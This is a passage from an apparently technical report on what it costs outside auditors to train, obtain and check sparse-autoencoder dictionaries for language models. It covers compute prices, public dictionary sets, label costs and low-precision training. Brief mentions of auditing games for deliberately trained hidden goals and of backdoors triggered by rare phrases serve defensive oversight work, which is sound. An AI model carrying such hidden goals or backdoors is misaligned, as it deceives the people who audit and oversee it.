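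Storage grows in the same way. Lieberum and colleagues used four bytes per number, so the formula gives 115 terabytes for one site in Gemma 2 9B, close to the 110 or so they report. Gemma Scope as a whole stored about 22 petabytes. McDougall and colleagues report that its successor, Gemma Scope 2, stored about 110 petabytes and has more than a trillion dictionary parameters in total.

Google stored the activations because it trained many dictionaries on each set. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. But a single training run on Gemma 2 9B had to read more than a gigabyte per second from disk. An outsider who knows in advance which dictionaries to train can train them while the model runs, without storing the activations.

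### Why cross-layer dictionaries grow with the square of the layers

A set of ordinary transcoders has one encoder and one decoder per layer, so doubling the number of layers doubles the set. In a cross-layer transcoder, features also write to later layers, so each layer's features need a separate decoder for their own layer and for every later one. A model with L layers therefore needs L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders, which is 136 decoders for 16 layers and 528 for 32.

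In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta with about a billion parameters. With 65,536 features per layer and vectors of 2,048 entries, each encoder or decoder has 134 million parameters. The whole transcoder therefore has about 20 billion parameters, compared with 4.3 billion for a set of single-layer transcoders of the same width. Training used only 300 million tokens and took 17 hours on eight H100s, which costs about $530 at the November median price.

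Both they and Google reduced the work by exploiting sparsity. Only a few features are active on any token, so the software can look up those features' directions and skip the rest. McDougall and colleagues report that the number of operations then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, so they had to split the decoders across many devices. For their crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from several layers, they limited the problem by using only four layers of each model.

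### A model with a trillion parameters

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations from a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter predecessor of Kimi K3. Goodfire recorded the activations of one layer over 3 billion tokens. Compressed, they filled about 33 terabytes.

Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts that uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so the formula gives 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations for the harvest. Each vector has 7,168 entries, and storing all the vectors at two bytes per entry would take 43 terabytes before compression. Goodfire does not report the size of the dictionary it trained. Training one with 131,072 features would add less than a fifth to the number of operations.

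The harvest ran at 14,000 tokens per second on each group of eight GPUs. Ten groups together finished in six hours, so the job took 10 × 8 × 6 = 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire does not name the type of GPU or give a price. At the November median price for an H200, $4.61 an hour, the job would cost about $2,200. Sarı found H200 offers from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, which would put the cost between about $1,000 and $6,600. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied H200 price of $6.88 an hour in late November, or about $3,300 for the job.

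The low cost depended on Goodfire's software. According to Goodfire, a simpler approach would have taken close to a week on the same 80 GPUs. That is roughly 13,000 GPU-hours, or $60,000. To avoid this, its engineers modified SGLang, an open-source inference server. An inference server is software for answering many users' requests at once, and it keeps the GPUs busy by combining requests and dividing the model between GPUs.

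Goodfire also used existing text, which a model can process in parallel. Generating new text is much slower because the model has to produce it one token at a time. The modified server copied each activation to a spare area of GPU memory and carried on with the next computation. A separate process moved the copies to ordinary memory, and another compressed them and wrote them to disk. Because the server mixes pieces of different texts, the software also had to record which text and position each vector came from.

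Recording every layer would add little to the model's computation but would take far more storage. Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so storing the residual stream from all of them would take about 2 petabytes, even with the same compression. An outsider can therefore afford to study one layer of a trillion-parameter model, but has to choose a useful one.

### Reusing earlier work

Inspectors can save computation by starting from an existing dictionary. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues used conversations to adjust the dictionaries they had already trained on the base models. They also built their cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders from single-layer dictionaries, after removing features that represented nearly the same concept in several layers. The adjusted features stayed fairly close to their starting points, which suggests that much of the earlier training remained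 useful.

Another approach is to keep the dictionary fixed and adjust the model. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) added small trainable matrices to Gemma-2-2B so that it made better predictions from the dictionary's reconstructions. They compared this with end-to-end training, which trains the dictionary to preserve the model's predictions and runs each training step through the model's later layers. To reach the same prediction loss, their method took 12 hours and end-to-end training took between 37 and 243 hours, depending on the target. But the adapted model differs from the one the developer published, so an auditor would have to check any finding on the original.

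Neighbouring layers also contain some of the same information, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* reports a test in which one layer's values, used unchanged to predict the next layer's, accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation. A learned mapping accounted for 59 per cent. These figures suggest that an inspector who saved money by training dictionaries for only some layers would miss a good deal. As a compromise, Google's Gemma Scope 2 offers a few sizes of dictionary at every layer and the full range of sizes at only four.

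Draye and colleagues shrank the stored activations for their Llama run from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by storing each number in one byte and then compressing the files. Storing the numbers in one byte meant rounding them, which introduced an error of 12.5 per cent into the stored activations.

### Labels, tests and failed attempts

Naming the features can cost far more than training the dictionary. The price of a label depends on the number of tokens the language model reads and writes:

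cost per feature = P_in (T_prompt + T_feature) + P_out · T_out

P_in and P_out are the prices of input and output tokens. T_prompt is the length of the instructions, T_feature is the length of the example passages, and T_out is the length of the answer. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that labelling all of the about 25,000 features in a dictionary for GPT-2 would cost $65 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o.

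Those prices do not include checking the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 to label and test 540 features, including $45 for the tests. At that rate, labeling and testing all 16,384 features in one of Karvonen's dictionaries would cost about $1,500, although the dictionary costs only 20 cents to train. Doing the same for the more than 30 million features in Gemma Scope would cost about $2.8 million. Cheaper language models lower these costs, but it still makes sense to find the features relevant to an audit first and label only those.

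Evaluation is also expensive. Training Chanin's 16 dictionaries took about 84 H100-hours, and running six tests on them at many points during training took another 500 to 650. At November prices, that is about $330 for training and at least $2,000 for testing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) trained 162 dictionaries on one workstation with four graphics cards, and each took between 30 minutes and two hours. Evaluating those and several hundred existing dictionaries took 150 to 200 GPU-hours, mostly for automatic labelling.

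The price of a successful run also excludes earlier attempts. A single transcoder costs $14 in the table above, but all the training, tuning and evaluation listed in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* took between 900 and 1,000 H200-hours, or more than $4,000. That does not include 50,000 to 80,000 requests to Claude to judge the results. An auditor can avoid much of this expense by using settings that others have tested, but still needs to check that those settings work on the model being audited.

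### Keeping a large model running

After training the dictionary, an inspector still needs to run the model for experiments such as steering. This costs little for Gemma-2-2B, which fits on a consumer graphics card. Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which would require 20 H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Servers usually contain eight H200s, so an inspector would probably rent 24, at a calculated cost of about $111 an hour.

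Using the model for 160 hours, roughly a month of working days, would cost about $18,000. Running it continuously for 30 days would cost $80,000. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the requirement to 16 GPUs and the cost to about $74 an hour, but the rounding might alter the behaviour the auditor wants to study. For a model this size, a month of experiments costs many times more than a harvest like Goodfire's.

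Waiting for cheaper hardware may not help. The price of an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then hardly changed through March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In Sarı's index, the median price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Large GPUs can also be hard to find. Sarı could confirm that only 30 per cent of H100 offers were available, compared with 57 per cent for the RTX 4090.

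Skilled staff may cost more than any of the smaller jobs. Goodfire does not say how long its engineers spent modifying SGLang, but a few weeks of one engineer's salary would exceed the $2,200 cost of the harvest. Shared software reduces this cost for others. Karvonen recommends a free package in which a researcher can add a new type of dictionary in a single file of about 350 lines. Draye and colleagues released one that combines training, labelling and tracing computations, because the existing tools for these tasks did not work well together.

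### How much of the work AI agents can do

AI agents can improve on the first label for a feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model and revises the label to fit the results. Each round of tests adds to the cost of labelling. When the system used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a revised label scored higher than the original for 79 per cent of 300 features. One feature was first labelled as expressions of knowledge about technology, but the tests showed that it responded to informal French.

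Agents are less reliable at choosing a feature that controls behaviour. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents access to a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 features. For each of 20 concepts, such as the Portuguese language, an agent wrote its own test texts, examined which features they activated and submitted one. The researchers compared its choice with a feature experts had selected.

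The best agent scored 93 and the experts 99 on a scale where 100 means a feature perfectly separates texts about the concept from other texts. The steering test measured how much strengthening the feature increased the concept's presence in the model's replies, and the best agent scored 31 and the experts 58 out of a possible 100. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score of the agents, so outsiders can do this work with an open-weight agent, and stronger models have appeared since. But the agents often misread their measurements. The task also named the concept in advance, so it did not test whether an agent could notice something nobody had asked about.

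Agents can also help design better dictionaries, as *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes. A researcher left Claude Opus 4.6 to experiment overnight with artificial activations whose true features were known. By morning it had raised the dictionary's F1 score, which measures how accurately features fire and has a maximum of 1, from 0.88 to 0.95. With occasional human suggestions it later reached 0.97, matching a classifier trained on the correct answers. Claude was sometimes overconfident. It once concluded that an idea did not work when a bug had kept the experiment from testing it.

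Each of these experiments took about 20 minutes on one GPU. The researcher has not been able to confirm that the improvements carry over to real language models, where results are noisy and a proper test of one change can easily cost more than $1,000.

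## Which ready-made dictionaries can outsiders use, and who controls them?

An inspector can download a ready-made dictionary instead of paying to train one. The largest public sets come from the companies that developed the models. Google published Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar set that Alibaba published for its Qwen models.

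Other groups have made dictionaries for models they did not develop. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents a set from Fudan University in Shanghai for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire released dictionaries for two Llama models in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Later that year, it released two for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters (*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*). Individuals and very small companies also post dictionaries, such as Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) and *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope*, which one user trained for a newer Qwen model.

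In the table, 16k stands for 16,384 features and 1m for about a million.

| Dictionaries | Maker | Models | Layers and widths | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Every layer at 16k and 256k; four layers at up to 1m | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Every layer, 32k to 128k | Qwen's own licence |
| Llama Scope | Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer at 32k and 128k | Free download, with training code |
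| Llama 3.3 70B SAE | Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 | Llama 3.3 Community License |
| DeepSeek R1 SAEs | Goodfire | DeepSeek R1, 671B | Layer 37 | Free download |
| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | An individual | Qwen3.8-27B | Every layer, 40k | Free download |
| Qwen 3.5 9B SAE | Kroonen AI | Qwen3.5-9B | Layer 16, 16k | Apache 2.0 |

### What the sets contain

Google provides separate dictionaries for the base and chat versions of each Gemma 3 model. McDougall and colleagues recommend that most users start with the four layers that have the full range of widths, which are about 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through the model. For these layers, they recommend dictionaries with 64k or 256k features and an L0 of 30 to 60. The set of dictionaries that covers every layer is mainly for tracing computations from one layer to the next.

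Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream. It has 14 groups of dictionaries, two for each of its seven models. Each group has one dictionary per layer, for a total of 544 dictionaries. For the two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one group has 32k features per dictionary and the other has 128k, to capture finer distinctions.

Alibaba trained the dictionaries for six of the seven models on the base version, and those for Qwen3.5-27B on the chat version, the kind people normally talk to. Qwen's model card says that using a base model's dictionary on later versions is reasonable in most situations. An auditor would still need to test this on the version being audited, since chat training can change what the model represents.

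The terms of use also differ. Google's licence allows anyone to reuse and adapt the dictionaries if they give credit. Qwen's model card prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", and prohibits generating harmful content. Users who break these rules automatically lose their authorisation, and the project's owner has the final say on what the rules mean. The ban on harmful content could be a problem for auditors, who may have to steer a model into producing it to find out whether the model's safeguards hold. It is unclear whether an audit for a regulator or a paying client would count as scientific research.

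Llama Scope has dictionaries for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of all 32 layers, plus a transcoder for each layer. Each comes in two widths, making 256 in total. He et al. trained them on SlimPajama, a public text collection, and published their training code.

Goodfire trained its Llama dictionaries on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Researchers have since used the 70B dictionary in auditing games, where auditors look for behaviour deliberately trained into a model. For its DeepSeek R1 dictionaries, Goodfire used a general reasoning dataset, which it published, and a mathematics dataset. Because few outsiders can run a model that large, Goodfire also published databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Anyone can read these on an ordinary computer, but testing a feature's effect requires running the model.

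Goodfire found that steering R1 from the first token of its reasoning did not work. Steering had to start after the model had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". An inspector who did not know this might test a feature by steering too early and wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

One person made *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope*, which covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, as many as Alibaba covered in its own 27B model. But each dictionary was trained on only 110 million tokens, all from coding tasks, and leaves between 6 and 23 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. An earlier version, trained on less than half as much coding text, did better on the model's written reasoning. The dictionaries were made to help speed up code generation, so they are likely to have gaps for an auditor studying, say, medical advice.

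### Working without a cluster

SAELens is a free Python package for training, loading and analysing dictionaries. The user names a set of dictionaries and a layer, and the package downloads and loads the matching dictionary. SAELens' *qwen3.5-27b* page lists Alibaba's dictionaries for that model by layer. Users don't have to write separate code for each maker's file format, but they still need a GPU that can run the model.

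Neuronpedia is a website where people can study features without their own GPU. A feature's page shows the passages that activate it most, the output tokens it makes more likely, and usually an automatic label. For some models, visitors can also enter their own text, steer the replies or draw attribution graphs. The site's search covers more than 50 million features and other directions. The site is active, and its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced new tools in October 2026.

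Much of Neuronpedia's recent material comes from individual researchers. The site has dictionaries by Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 7B, and by Karvonen for four Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. But coverage is often thin. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), which announced the addition of Qwen-Scope, listed one middle layer for each of three models. Visitors can browse stored examples on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page but cannot run new text. To test a feature on their own prompts, they have to download the dictionary and run the model elsewhere.

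The labels vary in quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled one feature of Llama 3.3 70B "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", a list of words in three languages with no obvious concept behind it. Neuronpedia shows no score for how well the label predicts the feature's activity. Visitors can generate another label with a different language model.

In August 2026 Neuronpedia published interp-engine, the software that runs its service. It can read and change a model's activations at 34 standard points. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that it is more than 40 times as fast as the widely used Transformers package on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model. Neuronpedia also compared the engine's results with those of other packages on more than 50 models and found several errors in those packages. Auditors should run a similar comparison, because a bug that returns the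 wrong activations could be mistaken for a discovery about the model.

People who want to design their own experiments on a large model can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that keeps open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Users write their experiments with a Python package called NNsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) explains that the package first records the requested operations as a graph, for example "save the vector at layer 20, add this direction, return the prediction". NDIF then carries out the operations while the model runs on its own machines, and sends back the results.

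This lets many people share one copy of a model that none of them could afford to run. They can use only the models NDIF hosts. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, these included several sizes of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 series in April 2026. Some models in that series are far smaller than the original R1, so anyone hoping to use Goodfire's dictionary would need to check which ones are running. An auditor using NDIF must also trust its operators to run unaltered weights and keep the experiments confidential.

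### Small models and old models

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, is the largest model in the table with dictionaries for every layer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 times as many. Its weights have been on Hugging Face since July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. DeepSeek R1 is closer to Kimi K3 in size, at about a quarter as large, but only one of its layers has public dictionaries.

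An inspector cannot use a small model's dictionary on a large one. For instance, the activation vectors of Qwen3.5-27B have 5,120 entries, while those of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B have 2,048, so a dictionary for one does not fit the other. Even models with vectors of the same length learn their own directions during training. A dictionary can be useful on a fine-tuned version of the model it came from, but a separately trained model needs a new one.

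Some dictionaries for very large models are not public. Goodfire used its dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking to steer the model's reasoning, but in June 2026 its Hugging Face page listed six models for download, none of them for Kimi K2. Harvesting one layer would cost a few thousand dollars by the earlier estimate, so a well-funded auditor could probably make their own dictionary. Matching Gemma Scope 2's coverage on a model of that size would be a far larger project.

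Dictionaries also tend to lag behind the newest models. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers a family that Google has since replaced with Gemma 4. Qwen-Scope covers Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but Qwen3.8 is already available. An auditor who wants to inspect a model soon after its release will usually have to train a dictionary.

### Checking a developer's dictionary

Google made Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba made Qwen-Scope, each for inspecting its own models. The companies also chose the training text, layers, widths and sparsity. Neuronpedia, rather than either company, generates the labels on its site, although Lin and Chanin mention using Google's Gemini to label a Gemma feature.

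A dictionary learns only from what its training text triggers in the model, so an ordinary choice of text could cause an auditor to miss something that nobody meant to hide. Alibaba used what Deng and colleagues call "in-house pretraining data", so outsiders cannot search the text to check what it left out. A company could also remove incriminating features before publication. Neither company is known to have done so, but an independent audit should not have to assume that they haven't.

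Because the model's weights are public, an auditor can choose passages relevant to the audit, run them through the model, and compare the dictionary's reconstruction error with its error on ordinary text. A much larger error on, say, conversations about weapons would suggest that the dictionary covers that subject poorly. The auditor can also measure how much the reconstructions worsen the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues found that this damage was consistently greater for residual-stream dictionaries than for those trained on attention or MLP outputs, so auditors should only compare dictionaries of the same type.

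Published scores are harder to compare than they look. The usual formula for explained variance divides the error by the activations' variation around their average. He and colleagues instead divide by the activations' full squared length:

explained variance = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

Suppose the average squared length is 100, the variation around the average is 50 and the squared error is 10. This formula, which divides the error by the squared length, gives a score of 90 per cent. The usual one divides the error by the variation and gives the same dictionary 80 per cent. Auditors should therefore recalculate the scores with a single formula. They can repeat the original test closely for Llama Scope, since the text is public, but can only approximate it for Gemma Scope 2.

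A dictionary with low error can still miss a feature, so a stronger check is to train a new dictionary at one layer and look for features that the developer's lacks. Individuals can do this. Kroonen AI collected activations from 50 million tokens of public text and trained its dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B in about four hours on one RTX 4090.

To compare two dictionaries, the auditor can take each feature direction d in one and find the direction g in the other for which d · g is highest. If all directions have length 1, a result near 1 means that the two dictionaries contain nearly the same feature. Some features will have no match even when nothing is wrong, since separate training runs find partly different features. As a baseline, the auditor can use Google's release, which includes copies of certain dictionaries trained from different random starting points. Suppose 60 per cent of the features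 in one Google copy have a close match in another. A figure of 55 per cent for the auditor's dictionary would then be of little concern, but 20 per cent would need an explanation. Part of any difference will come from the auditor's use of different text.

Auditors can check individual features the way Deng and colleagues at Alibaba did. The researchers were looking for the cause of endless repetition, a fault in which a model gets stuck on the same words. They compared activations at the first and last occurrence of a repeated token and picked out the features whose activation had increased most. Strengthening those features made normal replies repetitive, and suppressing them reduced the fault. The researchers had expected endless repetition and requested repetition to have separate features. But the features they found were also highly active when a user had asked the model to repeat a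 question, so an auditor who relied on a label such as "endless repetition" would have raised false alarms.

Without the training text and full training records, an outsider cannot confirm how the company made a dictionary or learn which other versions it tried and rejected. An outsider who retrains a dictionary at one layer also learns little about the other layers. Llama Scope requires the least trust of the sets that cover every layer, because its makers did not develop the model and anyone with enough hardware can repeat their work from public text and code.

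Dictionary makers that are independent of a model's developer can also limit what outsiders can check. Besides the dictionary it released, Kroonen AI trained a second one on a version of Qwen3.5-9B that it had fine-tuned to have a particular personality, and reported that some features existed only in that version. It did not publish the second dictionary, so others cannot check the comparison.

The supporting tools Neuronpedia and SAELens belong to the same organisation, and Neuronpedia lists Anthropic among its funders. Both tools are open source, so an auditor worried about these ties could run a private copy.

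### The case for using them anyway

Outsiders use the developers' sets largely because nobody else has made anything as extensive. Google DeepMind (2025) described Gemma Scope 2 as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. Based on the sizes of their matrices, Fudan University's Llama Scope has about 170 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope about 250 billion, compared with more than a trillion for Gemma Scope 2. Llama Scope covers one 8-billion-parameter model, while Qwen-Scope covers seven models of up to 35 billion parameters.

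Developers also have better text for training dictionaries. A dictionary trained on the same data mixture as the model is more likely to include the rarer subjects the model learned about. Outsiders using a public collection have to guess at that mixture, and could miss features for material the developer has not disclosed.

Shared dictionaries also make research easier to check. If two groups use the same one, they can refer to a feature by its number and repeat each other's experiments. With separate dictionaries, they would first have to establish that they meant the same feature. Zhengfu He and colleagues hoped that Llama Scope would give researchers a "common language".

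Google has also encouraged criticism of its tools. McDougall and colleagues list open problems for users to work on, including comparing SAEs with simpler methods, testing whether feature labels are reliable, and using SAEs in auditing games to look for hidden goals. Alibaba's report focuses on improving its models, for example by reducing unwanted switches between languages, and leaves the detection of deception and hidden objectives to future work.

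An auditor can sensibly search a developer's dictionary for leads, then confirm anything important on the original model and with an independently trained dictionary. This approach depends on companies continuing to publish their dictionaries. In July 2026, Google's Gemma Scope page still offered dictionaries only for Gemma 3. Anyone studying Gemma 4 could use Chanin's dictionaries or train their own.

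## How far do cheap dictionaries fall short of those the laboratories build?

An outsider can train a dictionary of 16,384 features for about 20 cents. OpenAI has trained one with 16 million features, and Anthropic one with 34 million. A cheap dictionary might also fall short in ways other than size. Dictionaries of any size lose some information in a model's activations, and the laboratories now also use other tools.

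### Why rare concepts need large dictionaries

The first very large dictionaries date from 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. All three explained at least 65 per cent of the variance with fewer than 300 features active on a token. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages, and even in images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. But about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest, so the largest had only about 12 million working features.

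OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had fewer features but wasted far less of them. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens. They also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts how the error falls as the computing budget rises:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

L is the share of the variance that the dictionary fails to explain, and C is the compute used to train the dictionary as a fraction of that used to train GPT-4. With a billionth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives an error of 0.41. A hundred times more compute reduces this to 0.31, and another hundred times to 0.24. In the formula, the error never falls below 0.09, however much compute is used. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain noise, or some other structure that a sparse dictionary cannot represent.

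Wider dictionaries also need more text. For dictionaries trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Going from 16,384 features to about a million, a 64-fold increase, would take about 15 times as many tokens. Each token would also take 64 times as much compute, so total compute would rise about 950-fold. Larger models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

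OpenAI's dictionary had about 1,000 times as many features as one of Karvonen's 20-cent dictionaries and used 200 times as much text. That implies about 200,000 times the compute, not counting any difference in vector length.

The extra features and text matter most for rare concepts. Training reduces the average error, so a dictionary with few features learns the common concepts first. If one concept appears once in 10,000 tokens and another once in 10 million, a feature for the first reduces the average error 1,000 times as much, assuming each feature helps equally whenever its concept appears. The rare concept gets its own feature only if the dictionary is wide enough to have covered the common ones and the training text contains enough examples. A collection of 200 million tokens would contain about 20 examples of it, while one of 40 billion would contain about 4,000.

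Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts generally need larger dictionaries to represent them. An auditor on a small budget could collect training text in which a rare concept is common, but only for a concept they already suspect is important.

Wider dictionaries are also more prone to feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a general one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) explains this by deriving conditions that the best possible dictionary must meet. One is that no feature can fire only when another does. A model might represent both "base64", a way of writing data as text, and "digits in base64". The second fires only when the first does, so an ideal dictionary could not list both and would replace the general feature with separate ones for digits, letters and so on. As the dictionary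 widens, this splitting continues until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. An auditor who finds only the narrow features therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the general concept.

### A million features on one GPU

Memory limits how wide a dictionary an outsider can train. Adam, the standard training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter, called the optimiser state, and uses them to set the size of the next update. A dictionary of 1,048,576 features for Gemma-2-2B has about 4.8 billion parameters. At the usual four bytes per number, the parameters and optimiser state take up 58 gigabytes, and the gradients add another 19. That leaves almost no room on an 80-gigabyte H100 for the rest of the computation.

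Goodfire tested how much memory an outsider can save by storing the numbers used in training less precisely. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (2026), posted under the username chanind-goodfire, compares 11 recipes on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. The main dictionaries had 32,768 features and were trained on 500 million tokens.

The most revealing test used the tokens at the start of each text, which the researchers had left out of training. Gemma's activations on those tokens are about 14 times as long as usual. The table gives each recipe's reconstruction error on them for Gemma, as a multiple of the error at full precision.

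| Recipe | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 8-bit matrix multiplication, one scale per matrix | 0.98 |
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit optimiser state | 0.99 |
| Full precision (32-bit throughout) | 1.00 |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication, one scale per row | 1.03 |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication, one scale per row, more precise gradients | 1.05 |
| 16-bit weights, 16-bit optimiser state | 1.22 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer state, stochastic rounding | 2.10 |
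| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer state | 23.5 |
| 16-bit weights, 4-bit integer state | 24.4 |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication, 8-bit integer state | 30.9 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit floating-point state | 65.7 |

Lowering the precision of the weights and multiplications did almost no harm. The large errors appeared when the optimiser state was stored in 8 bits or fewer, and stochastic rounding removed most of them.

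An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. Suppose neighbouring values are 1 apart and a running average should rise by 0.1. Ordinary rounding removes the increase at every step, so the average may never move. Stochastic rounding raises it by a full 1 with a probability of 10 per cent, so the small changes add up correctly over many steps. In Goodfire's test, this took no extra memory and made each step about 1.6 per cent slower.

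Storing weights in 16 bits and optimiser state in 8 bits reduced peak memory for a dictionary of 262,144 features from 49.6 to 22.5 gibibytes and made training 1.4 times as fast. Recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them halved memory again, but made training take 31 to 39 per cent longer. With both methods, a dictionary of 1,048,576 features fitted on one H100 alongside Gemma-2-2B. That dictionary is as wide as Anthropic's smallest for Claude 3 Sonnet and Google's widest for Gemma 3.

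The researchers trained the million-feature dictionary for only 200 steps, which shows that it can be trained but not whether it is any good. They measured quality only for dictionaries of up to 524,288 features. At the speed they recorded, training the million-feature dictionary on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours and cost about $104 at the November median price for an H100. Matching OpenAI's 16 million features and 40 billion tokens at the same speed per feature would take about 34,000 GPU-hours, or $133,000, for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model.

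Lower precision caused a different problem in JumpReLU dictionaries, which learn a threshold for each feature. With identical settings, the full-precision version had 17 active features per token (its L0) and the 8-bit version had 70, a difference that did not show in the training loss. Keeping the optimiser state for the thresholds in full precision largely fixed the problem, although that evidence comes from a single shorter run. L0 is worth measuring when training such a dictionary, since it may be far from the intended value.

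### Errors that an average hides

The researchers also ran the newer, 113-task version of sparse probing on 72 of these dictionaries. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random text with the property above a random text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

The recipe with the 8-bit optimiser state had made the error on large activations more than 23 times worse, but this benchmark showed no clear harm. The 8-bit state lowered the score on Gemma by 0.0027, which is less than the 0.0056 variation between full-precision runs with different random starting points.

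Size also had little effect on benchmark scores. The researchers trained 12 dictionaries with between 32,768 and 524,288 features, on between 114 million and 909 million tokens. Their scores ranged from 0.775 to 0.792, and the benchmark could not reliably detect differences smaller than 0.028. But each dictionary's error on large activations was between 8 and 5,508 times its error on ordinary tokens. This ratio tended to rise with both width and the amount of training text. All 12 used 8-bit optimiser state, but low precision alone doesn't explain the rise, because at full precision the ratio still rose from 2.8 to 17 when the width quadrupled from 32,768 to 131,072 features.

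The flat scores come from one layer of one model, so they are weak evidence that larger dictionaries are no better at representing concepts. When Gao and colleagues looked for 61 known concepts in GPT-2 small, using one feature for each, larger dictionaries generally did better.

Worryingly for auditors, the average error hides this failure almost completely. If one token in 10,000 had an error 66 times the normal size, the average would rise by only 0.65 per cent. Auditors are often looking for events at least that rare, such as a backdoor triggered by one unusual phrase.

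Goodfire's study does not show how often this happens with rare concepts. The tokens it tested had activations of unusual size, and every text begins with one of these tokens. The researchers also left out of training a group of tokens with smaller activations than normal, and on those every recipe's error stayed between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error. So absence from the training data was not enough to cause the failure. Dorrell, though, found that real dictionaries meet the conditions for a good dictionary on their own training text and increasingly fail them as text becomes less similar to it. This is another reason for auditors to measure a dictionary's error on the kind of text they are investigating.

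### What is lost between the activations and the features

A probe trained directly on Gemma's activations scored 0.926 on the same 113 tasks, meaning it ranked about 7 in 100 pairs of texts in the wrong order. The classifiers built on dictionary features misranked about 22 in 100. For Qwen2.5-3B, the direct probe scored 0.916.

This comparison exaggerates how much information the dictionaries lose. The direct probe could use all 2,304 numbers in the activation vector, while the classifiers using dictionary features were limited to one, two or five features. If a dictionary spreads a concept over 20 features, the information is still there, but such a classifier misses most of it. An auditor reading features one at a time would have the same difficulty. Even very large dictionaries do lose some information, though. Replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from OpenAI's dictionaries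 made the model much worse at predicting text.

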